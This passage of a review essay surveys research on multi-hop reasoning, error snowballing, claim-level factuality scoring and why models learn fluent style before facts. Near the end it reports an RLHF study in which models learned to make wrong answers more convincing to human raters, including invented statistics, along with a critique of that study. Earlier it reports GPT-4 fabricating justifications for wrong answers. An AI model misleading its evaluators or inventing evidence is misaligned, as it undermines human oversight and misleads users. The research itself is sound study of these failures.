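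The researchers also ran Qwen3 8B with written reasoning switched on. They report that, even with sixteen irrelevant documents in the prompt, it scored at least as well as it did with the relevant passages alone. Written reasoning plausibly helps here because a model that has written "Eldon" can search the documents for that name. However, the model produced about six times as much output on NeoQA, and the result comes from a single small model. The paper is also inconsistent, since according to an appendix, this model also lost accuracy on MuSiQue when irrelevant documents were present. Telling it where to look still raised its MuSiQue scores by 3 to 5 points, so it must have been overlooking some evidence.

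When models didn't write out their reasoning, instructions that pointed to the wrong documents lowered their scores on MuSiQue but did little harm on NeoQA. The researchers attribute this to how the facts depend on each other. One NeoQA question asks how much time passed between two events, and a model can find the two dates in either order. In the MuSiQue example, it can't look for Eldon until it has read about Dane. The copyright argument has both kinds of step, because a model can look up the seventy-year rule at any point but needs Orwell's name before it can look up his death. NeoQA was also multiple-choice, however, and the options may have helped models recover from the misleading instructions.

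### Right answers without the right steps

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked models two-hop questions whose two supporting documents could be in different languages. One question was which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position as chief of protocol. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped every question that the models could answer without reading both documents.

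Changing the language of the first document lowered the average score across models by less than one point, while changing the language of the second lowered it by 8.5 points. Some of the larger drop could come from translation, because the second document contains the answer, which the model then has to translate, and the score depends on how many words match the expected answer. But when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 answers from one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, reasoning errors were more common than answers in the wrong language.

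The researchers then asked Gemma the two sub-questions separately. It answered both correctly in up to 18 percent of the cases where it had got the whole question wrong, with the highest share for Chinese questions with Chinese documents. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the average was between 5 and 11 percent. These figures are shares of the wrong answers, so they can't be compared with GPT-3's compositionality gap of 40 percent, which is a share of the questions whose parts GPT-3 answered correctly. The lower figures for mixed languages don't show that combining the facts was easier, because other kinds of error also became more common and increased the total number of wrong answers.

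More surprisingly, Gemma sometimes answered the full question correctly but got the first sub-question wrong. With Chinese questions and mixed languages, 33 percent of its correct answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question alone. For English questions the figure was 12 percent, or 7 percent when the documents were also in English. Gemma still seems to have used the first document rather than guessing from the second. When the researchers deleted parts of the input to see how the answer's probability changed, the first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined influence. Adding other documents on similar topics also lowered the scores. Gemma seems to have used information about the bridge entity that it could not state when asked, though the scoring may also have rejected some names because of their spelling in translation.

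Telling the model to think step by step only partly fixed the failures to combine. Supplying the correct sub-questions, and inserting the answer to the first into the second, raised the average score on those cases from 7 to 40 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding what to ask, which a real user would leave to the model. The remaining errors are odd because the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, so the prompt already contained that answer by the final step. A score of only 40 percent suggests that something besides reasoning was going wrong, possibly the wording of the final answer.

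Meng and colleagues chose these sub-questions themselves, so the results do not show whether the steps a model writes itself produce its answer. Written steps do not always produce the answer, since GPT-3 often reached the right product after a mistake in its working in the multiplication experiments by Dziri and colleagues. One can use the premise test to check whether a step matters, by changing "Eldon, Missouri" to "Eldon, Iowa" in the model's own reasoning and letting it continue. If it still answers Miller County, the answer did not depend on that step. If it switches to Wapello County, the step mattered, although the model may also have used information that it never wrote down.

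### Chemistry questions with and without the papers

Specialist fields are a harder test of memory, and users are most likely to supply documents there. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChemComp, a set of 1,188 chemistry questions drawn mainly from recent research papers. Each question has one to four hops, and each hop comes from a different source text. One question describes formic acid, without naming it, as a substance made from carbon dioxide and asks which process uses it as a safer substitute for carbon monoxide gas. The answer is carbonylation reactions.

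The models correctly answered 25 to 45 percent of the questions from memory and 53 to 73 percent when the prompt contained the relevant passages. GPT-5 improved from 45 to 72 percent. Even with the passage in the prompt, the models correctly answered only 61 to 81 percent of one-hop questions, which don't require combining facts. GPT-5 scored about 75 percent on one-hop questions and 68 percent on four-hop ones, so most of its remaining errors can't be due to a failure to combine facts.

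Flawed questions account for some of the errors. Chemists reviewed a sample of 120 and rejected 10 percent, mostly because the questions had more than one valid answer. The researchers had used language models to write the questions and to judge whether each response matched the expected answer, so a model could lose a point for giving another valid one.

These scores also understate what models can do with the passages, because some of the models answered immediately. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, used the ChemComp questions to compare four conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models tested in all four.

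| | Memory only | Relevant passages | Passages and an instruction to reason step by step | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 56 | 78 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 68 | 81 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 40 | 73 | 83 | 86 |

GPT-4o had the same passages in the second and third conditions, and writing out its reasoning halved its error rate from 44 to 22 percent. Even the version of Claude that already reasoned before answering gained 10 points from the instruction, which made its reasoning about three times as long. Much of these models' apparent failure to use documents therefore came from answering with too little reasoning. They still got about a fifth of the questions wrong, presumably including many of the faulty ones.

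### Searching one hop at a time

In the last condition, the model had to find the passages itself, with up to five searches of a collection of chemistry texts. After each search, it wrote a partial answer and used it to decide on the next query. It scored 3 or 4 points higher than when it had all the right passages from the start. Longer output can't fully explain the difference, since Claude without extended thinking wrote less when it searched than when it reasoned over the supplied passages. Astaraki and colleagues think taking in the evidence in stages helps. But each search also returned ten passages, some of which may have contained useful information missing from the supplied ones.

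Searching in stages makes an early mistake more serious, because each search depends on the answer to the one before. If a system wrongly identifies Lloyd Dane as coming from Eldon, Iowa, its next search will find an accurate page that places that town in Wapello County. The system can then cite a reliable source for the county and still be wrong about Dane. Checking that citation would not reveal the error, which happened one search earlier.

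Similarly, models in the chemistry runs sometimes settled on a substance that resembled the right one and kept searching for it, for example by collecting passages about benzylic compounds when the question required phenoxyl ones. The share of questions affected ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5 to 24 percent for Mistral Large. Runs with this mistake ended in a correct answer 31 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for other runs. The mistake probably explains only part of that difference, because questions about easily confused substances are likely to be harder anyway.

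The models' searches also missed some facts entirely. Average accuracy was 49 percent when the searches missed at least one hop and 78 percent when they found every hop. One cause was stopping too early. GPT-5 often answered after a single search, even on questions with three or four hops. On the questions it had answered wrongly when given the passages, these quick answers were right only about 64 percent of the time.

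Most errors, however, came after a successful search. In 87 percent of the wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, though the model might have had no way to identify it without the earlier hops. In 59 percent of the wrong answers, the searches had found every hop.

Search can even turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened with 6.7 percent of the questions that models got right from memory on average, and with 14 percent for Mistral Large. Some of those reversals may be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer when it is asked the same question twice.

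### Questions that do not give away the path

The wording of the question about Lloyd Dane hints that the model should find the birthplace first and then the county. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 questions without such hints for *Demystifying deep search*. One asks who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is, whereas a conventional multi-hop question might ask for the husband of the stepmother of Cornes's brother.

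On the open web, a model could look this up directly, so the researchers built a restricted copy of Wikipedia that hides the direct link and reveals each name in the chain only after the model has visited the previous page. A model that starts with Kane Cornes has to discover that his brother is Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole and that her husband is Graham Cornes, then infer that Graham is probably Kane's father. Brothers can have different fathers, so the model also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

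The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5 percent. These models are now well behind the best systems, so current scores would probably be higher. The more lasting contribution is the method for separating search failures from reasoning failures. For each question, the researchers recorded which pages the model had visited and tested whether it knew the missing facts from memory. They also checked whether those pages contained enough evidence to answer the question another way.

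By this measure, GPT-5 had the facts it needed for 79 percent of the questions, so it must have failed on at least 28.5 percent of all the questions despite having those facts. In about a third of the cases where it had enough information, Song and colleagues attribute the failure to clutter from the search, such as irrelevant pages and dead ends, because GPT-5 could have answered correctly from clean evidence. GPT-5 also seldom declined to answer when it lacked the facts.

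The researchers tried to reduce these failures with a system that stores each piece of evidence under a label and checks every claim in a proposed answer against it. It raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 20 to 25 percent. The checks can reject unsupported claims, but they don't help the model choose which page to visit next.

Even these questions are much more constrained than a request for an argument. Each has one short answer, and the researchers know in advance at least one route to it, so they can calculate whether a model had enough information. Nobody has such a route for an open question, where two good answers may rely on different facts and reach different but defensible conclusions. An evaluator then has to start from what the model wrote and check its claims.

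## Checking long answers claim by claim

Evaluators score an answer to an open question by splitting it into claims, checking each claim against a source and reporting the share that the source supports. Labeling each claim also shows where in the answer the false ones fall, and researchers have used these labels to study whether one error leads to another.

### Scoring an answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this method. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into claims, which the paper calls "atomic facts", and a second group of annotators compared these with Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

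number of supported claims / number of claims

and a system's score is the average over the questions it answered, so declining to answer costs nothing. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent and ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent. Perplexity AI, which searches the web, scored 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the people who appear most often in training data to 16 percent for those who appear least often.

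The annotators also labelled some claims irrelevant. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, these were nearly always claims that depended on an earlier unsupported one. For example, if a biography credits an actor with the wrong film, a correct statement about that film's director is irrelevant. Irrelevant claims count as failures in the score, and they made up about a quarter of each model's failures. So even in biographies, where most facts are independent of each other, a fair share of the failures came from earlier errors.

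All three systems were less accurate later in their answers. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons: biographies tend to begin with facts that appear often in training data, such as nationality and profession, and early errors may lead to later ones. Measuring accuracy by position alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

LongFact, a question set from 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. As *HalluLens* describes it, LongFact's automatic checker uses Google searches instead of a fixed source, and its score, F1@K, also rewards coverage. If P is the share of claims that the search results support and R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1, then

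F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to be more factual, set K to 100 and, like LongFact, asked for as many details and examples as possible. With that target, an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.60. An answer with 140 out of 200 scores 0.82, although it contains 60 unsupported claims instead of five. This may be a reasonable trade for an encyclopedia entry, but a single unsupported claim could undermine an argument.

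### Errors in the checking

Splitting an answer removes each claim from its context. A checker has to work out who "he" is before checking "He died in January 1950," and a mistake at that point changes the claim. The number of claims also depends on how finely the splitter divides each sentence, which affects the score because every claim counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists equal weight among its assumptions. The copyright answer that carries a wrong date forward has three true claims out of six, so it scores 50 percent. Adding six true claims about Orwell's schooling would raise the score to 75 percent without correcting the advice.

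A claim can also fail a check because the source is incomplete. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, seven were statements the relevant Wikipedia page did not support, such as a claim that an actor had given money to charity. Another three were annotators' mistakes. Conclusions are especially hard to look up. A reference work may give the date of Orwell's death, but it is unlikely to cover whether a particular publisher needs a licence in New York.

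Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so most later studies use a language model as the judge. The judge needs documents to check the claims against. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it approved 90 percent of the claims, while human annotators approved 58 percent. Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points for their automatic method, but this is the error in the average score, with the best judge chosen for each system. One judge was within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for Perplexity.

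An average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because wrongly approved claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Such labels are good enough for ranking models but less useful for studying how errors spread, since a single mislabelled claim can make a new error look like a continuation of an old one, or the reverse.

### False claims in defence of a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied how errors spread by writing 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time, which committed them to an answer before they had worked through the problem. ChatGPT was right about 40 percent of the time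 and GPT-4 only 17 percent.

The models justified every wrong answer. GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. The models therefore made many false claims that they could have rejected. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct answer to the checking questions was no, which favours a model inclined to say no.

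GPT-4 started from a false conclusion and generated false evidence for it, whereas in the copyright example, the error carried forward from a wrong date and the reasoning after it was correct. Claim-by-claim scoring treats these errors alike. Correcting the date repairs the copyright argument, but preventing GPT-4's error requires the model to work through the problem before it answers.

When asked to think step by step, the models answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed false claim about 95 percent of the time. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then based its next step on the one that didn't exist.

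### A long sum with every number supplied

The snowballing questions were hard to answer at once, so models were almost bound to make a first mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which every step is easy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

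Without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself explain the drop.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, so length was not the only problem. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were close to perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so size had largely solved the problem of length. However, a history full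 of mistakes still made them less accurate. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors.

This result did not hold for versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect, so the training seems to matter. The researchers also note that the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning had been removed from the conversation, and that their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Hiding old turns from an ordinary model had a similar benefit.

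Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now more than a year old. The results show that a language model does not have to fail after a few dozen dependent steps.

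Errors are harder to correct in an argument from memory than in this sum. In the sum, the dictionary and all the earlier words stay in the prompt, so a model can ignore a wrong total and calculate it again, but a model that has misremembered when Orwell died has nothing in the prompt to recalculate from. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in records of failed runs by AI agents, and estimate that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resemble it, depending on the benchmark. They based this estimate on reading descriptions of the failures and did not run an experiment to establish the cause.

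### Whether larger models become less reliable

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary factual prose and concluded that it gets worse as models grow. The study covered eleven open models from three families, with written reasoning switched off. Claude labelled the claims in their answers, using web searches or a fixed set of pages, and no human checked the labels.

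One result concerns neighbouring claims in answers by four Qwen3 models. The table covers only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics a model knew nothing about. The ratio comes from Chakrabarti.

| Model size (parameters) | Next claim unsupported after a supported one | Next claim unsupported after an unsupported one | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
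| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

An unsupported claim raises the risk that the next one is also unsupported by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. But from 1.7 billion parameters upward, the added risk is almost constant at about 20 percentage points. The factor keeps growing because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, so a similar increase is larger relative to their baseline risk. Even after an unsupported claim, the largest model was more reliable than the smallest.

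Chakrabarti's other main result is the relative rise in the share of unsupported claims from the beginning of an answer to the end. On biographies, the share rose by 1.6 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 229.6 percent for Qwen3-32B, which seems to support the title. The table applies each rise to the model's starting rate to give the share of unsupported claims at the end, which matters more to a reader. It covers the six Qwen3 models on biographies, on the open-ended questions of LongFact++ and on WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real conversations with chatbots.

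| Model | Biographies: start → end | LongFact++: start → end | WildHallucinations: start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% → 99% | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% → 95% | 38% → 57% | 66% → 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% → 92% | 27% → 49% | 59% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% → 69% | 21% → 42% | 50% → 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% → 36% | 19% → 34% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% → 45% | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |

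On biographies, the smallest model starts with 97 percent of its claims unsupported, so it has almost no room to get worse. The largest model's error rate rises much more, from 14 to 45 percent, but still ends at less than half the smallest model's. In all three families and on all three question sets, the largest model finishes with a lower error rate than the smallest. Neighbouring sizes don't always follow this pattern. Qwen3-32B ends with a higher error rate than Qwen3-14B on two of the sets, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

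Odds give a fairer comparison because they have no ceiling. Over the length of a biography, the odds that a claim is unsupported multiply by about 2.3 for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.9 for Qwen3-4B and 5.2 for Qwen3-32B, so there is no steady trend with size. Chakrabarti's headline figure, a decline that grows up to 39-fold, comes from comparing the relative rises of the 1.7B and 32B models. The data support the more modest conclusion that accuracy at the beginning of an answer is a poor guide to accuracy at the end, especially for models that begin well.

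Chakrabarti also tried to intervene after the first error. When a model's next-token probabilities diverged sharply from a larger model's, the method reduced the probability of the tokens with the most unusual disagreement. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent, so later errors were not inevitable after the first. But some of the improvement may come from the larger model's greater knowledge rather than from stopping one error from leading to another.

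Researchers detect guesses using semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run of them. A model may therefore seem unsure when it first invents a detail and more confident as it elaborates, which matters when deciding whether it should abstain.

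### Planting errors to find their effect

Neighbouring claims may both be false because they concern the same obscure episode. To test whether the first error caused the second, researchers have to change the first claim and leave everything else alone. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SALT that makes this possible. Each of its six main tasks has one correct long answer, such as the product of two matrices, the output of a program, or every animal named in a passage, in order. A program can check every unit of the answer, so the results do not depend on how a model splits or judges claims.

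Across more than 50 models, accuracy was higher early in the answer, and earlier mistakes strongly predicted later ones. When 15 percent of the previous units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. But difficult problems produce errors throughout an answer, so this does not establish that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

Amit and colleagues used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. The right letter at any position depends only on the input, so the researchers could corrupt or correct earlier letters in the model's answer without changing what should come next. They then had the model write the next letter again.

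Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance that the next one was right, and correcting them raised it by a smaller amount. The overall share of correct letters mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten. Length also had an effect. With the correctness of the earlier letters held constant, the chance of a correct letter fell by about 43 percentage points over the answer, with 95 percent of that fall occurring by the 67th letter. Amit and colleagues describe length as a limited background burden. Its effect is limited in duration, but a fall of 43 points is large. They did not vary length experimentally, so the estimate of its effect is less secure than the one for planted errors.

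The experiment shows that earlier mistakes can cause later ones even when the later answer doesn't logically depend on them. This may be partly because the model loses its place. A model copying a long sequence can use what it has already written to find its position in the input, and random wrong letters would make that harder. The scoring also compares answers position by position, so a single skipped letter can make most of the following ones count as wrong, which may help explain why the models averaged only 37.8 percent on such a simple rule. Neither problem has an equivalent in prose arguments.

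Amit and colleagues report that reasoning models were no more resilient to earlier mistakes than ordinary ones. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, but differences between the two designs could explain it. Sinha and colleagues planted the errors and let the model reason again before every addition. The comparison in SALT uses mistakes the models made themselves, and a reasoning model does all its reasoning before it writes the answer, so it can't reconsider between units if it has misunderstood the problem. A long report from a reasoning model is more like SALT if the model plans first and then writes without stopping, and more like Sinha and colleagues' running sum if it pauses to reason between sections.

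In SALT, reasoning made models considerably more accurate, but it also made their confidence a worse guide to which parts of an answer were wrong. A measure of how well confidence ranks correct parts above incorrect ones fell by 23 percent. This makes it harder to use confidence to decide which claims to check.

### Longer texts and longer answers

If errors snowballed without limit, doubling a text's length would more than double the number of errors. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted contradictions in fiction, which has the advantage that each story can be checked against itself. For example, a character's eyes can be any colour as long as the colour stays the same. The researchers gave about twenty systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had a language model search the stories for contradictions.

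The number of contradictions rose roughly linearly with story length, with a correlation of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A constant risk per page would produce this pattern. The growth is slower than one might expect, because the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows with the square of a story's length. Contradictions tended to appear around the middle of a story rather than cluster at the end, often about a quarter of the story's length after the fact they contradicted.

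This is evidence against runaway snowballing, at least for contradictions in stories. But it depends on the checker, which found only 55 percent of 1,000 errors planted in test stories. If the checker misses a larger share of errors in longer texts, the true count rises faster with length than the reported count. Two professional novelists found 17 percent of the same errors, so human checking is not a reliable standard at this length either.

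The checker found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.4 for the worst open model. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words, and roughly one in eleven contained a detected contradiction. A strong model can therefore keep invented facts consistent over many pages. Getting real facts right is a separate problem, because a consistent story can be entirely made up.

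Length is also related to error in short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways to detect hallucinations when two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered trivia and other factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so if you had one right and one wrong answer and guessed that the longer one was wrong, you would be correct about 67 to 69 percent of the time. Using the average length of ten sampled answers raised this to 71 to 72 percent, close to the 73 to 77 percent for semantic entropy.

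The researchers suggest that models add detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early errors lead to more. A simpler explanation is that uncertain models hedge or ramble. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is longer than a two-word answer. Length can be a warning sign when the question calls for a short reply, but shortening an answer wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. We can infer even less about reports, since a good report has to be long.

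### True claims in a bad argument

A list of true claims can still be a bad argument. Consider this version of the advice to the publisher:

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* appeared in 1949. Its British copyright has expired because more than seventy years have passed since publication. Its American copyright lasts until the end of 2044. The publisher therefore needs a licence only in New York.

Every fact in the passage is true, and so is the conclusion. But the word "because" is wrong, since the seventy years run from the author's death, not from publication. Splitting the passage into single facts usually removes that word, so a checker would give the answer full marks. The premise test would expose the error, because the same reasoning would still lead to the conclusion that the London edition is out of copyright if Orwell had died in 1960.

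Checking claims one by one can also miss omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose individual claims are accurate, but which says she was excluded from the line of succession without explaining how she returned to it and became queen. A coverage score such as F1@K would not reliably catch this, because it counts supported claims without distinguishing the ones the account needs.

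Li and colleagues check one relation between claims by comparing passages for contradictions, but claims can be consistent without supporting each other. In the running sum and in SALT, the rules of the task determine how each step follows from the input, so a program can mark the result. These tasks test whether a model follows a procedure accurately, whereas someone writing an argument also has to decide which facts are relevant and what they justify. To score those decisions, an evaluator would have to mark the claims and also judge whether the stated premises are enough to support each inference. People often disagree about whether premises are enough, and Min and colleagues restrict their method to facts that nobody would dispute.

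## Fluent style compared with factual accuracy

Most readers cannot check every claim in an answer, let alone every inference, so they also judge it by how well it is written. A confident tone and a clear structure are some evidence that a human writer knows the subject. They are weaker evidence in a language model's answer, because models learn to write this way much sooner than they learn the facts.

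### Why style is easier to learn

Claim 4 of the copyright argument is "British copyright in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* therefore ended with the year 2020." At least five connectives would work in this sentence (therefore, thus, hence, consequently and accordingly), and it also works with none. "Expired" or "lapsed" could replace "ended", but only one year is correct. A model that picks one of the five connectives at random will always produce an acceptable sentence, but if it picks at random from five years that include 2020, it will be wrong four times out of five.

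Training also gives a model far more practice at style. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the next word of real documents more probable, and each doubling of that probability lowers the loss on the word by one bit. To use made-up numbers, if a better sense of when to write "therefore" lowers the loss by a tenth of a bit at each of a billion places in the training data, the total reduction is 100 million bits. Knowing a date instead of guessing among a hundred years lowers the loss by about 6.6 bits each time the date appears, so the total for a date that appears in a thousand documents is only 6,600 bits. Famous facts appear more often, which helps explain why ChatGPT's biographies were so much more accurate for well-documented people.

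A model can also get the style right from nearby text alone. A few neighbouring words are enough to show that "ended with the year" is good English. To get the year right, the model needs the date of Orwell's death and the seventy-year rule, which may be several paragraphs back or not in the text.

### Copying a stronger model's manner

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested small models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Developers at the time were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly matched it. The researchers trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated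 about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 81 percent of the time afterward. ChatGPT, asked a second time, used a list again 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57 percent of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone before the training and 99 percent after only 20 million tokens of it.

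The copies did not gain ChatGPT's factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the largest model scored 20 percent before the training and 15 percent after it, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Some of the drop may be due to format, since the test requires the exact expected answer and the copies had learned to write conversationally. When the researchers instead trained the model on about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test, it scored 27 percent. Format may also explain some of that gain, or the practice may have helped the model recall facts it already stored.

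Gudibande and colleagues asked the crowd workers to judge overall quality, not accuracy, so workers who preferred a copy's answer had not necessarily misjudged the facts. But they could easily have missed errors. In one example, a copy explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. Its answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but the explanation was completely wrong. When GPT-4 acted as the judge, its preferences were much the same as the crowd workers'.

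The paper also warns that training a weaker model on a stronger model's facts can teach the weaker model to guess. If it has not stored a fact, each such example rewards it for asserting that fact anyway. Right-or-wrong test scoring also teaches models to guess.

### Which words chat training changes

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and people's preferences. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how many words this further training changes. They had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

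The base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were all the base model's first choices. Lin and colleagues compared two other pairs of models and got similar results. They conclude that the facts in a chatbot's answer come mainly from pretraining and that chat training mostly changes the presentation. They also found that base models given three well-styled examples and some general instructions matched or beat some chat-trained versions.

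The small share of changed tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conclusion depends on which tokens changed. The base model always read the chat model's preceding text, so once the chat model had written "sorry", the base model only had to continue a refusal. Chat training often introduced words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which can determine whether a model answers or abstains. Arbuzov and colleagues put the share of key tokens in an answer at about 9 percent, so a change to 8 percent of tokens could in principle affect nearly all of them.

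It also applies only to the chat training of the time. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) agrees that much of the change from such training is superficial but argues that reasoning ability may not be. Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment supports this distinction, because training models to reason protected them from their earlier mistakes, while prompting them to reason did not.

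### Rewarding what raters approve

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters may approve an answer because it is right or because it is convincing, and the training rewards both.

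In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table compares their judgements before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

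| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely changed, but their wrong answers became more convincing. One answer included invented economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing with it. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which raters noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, including those for wrong answers.

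In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. The model that assigned the rewards received none of the story, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check the answer. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

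When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing, RLHF with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model learned so little, but probably not all of the original result. The critics didn't repeat the human study or correct the other two versions of the experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup.

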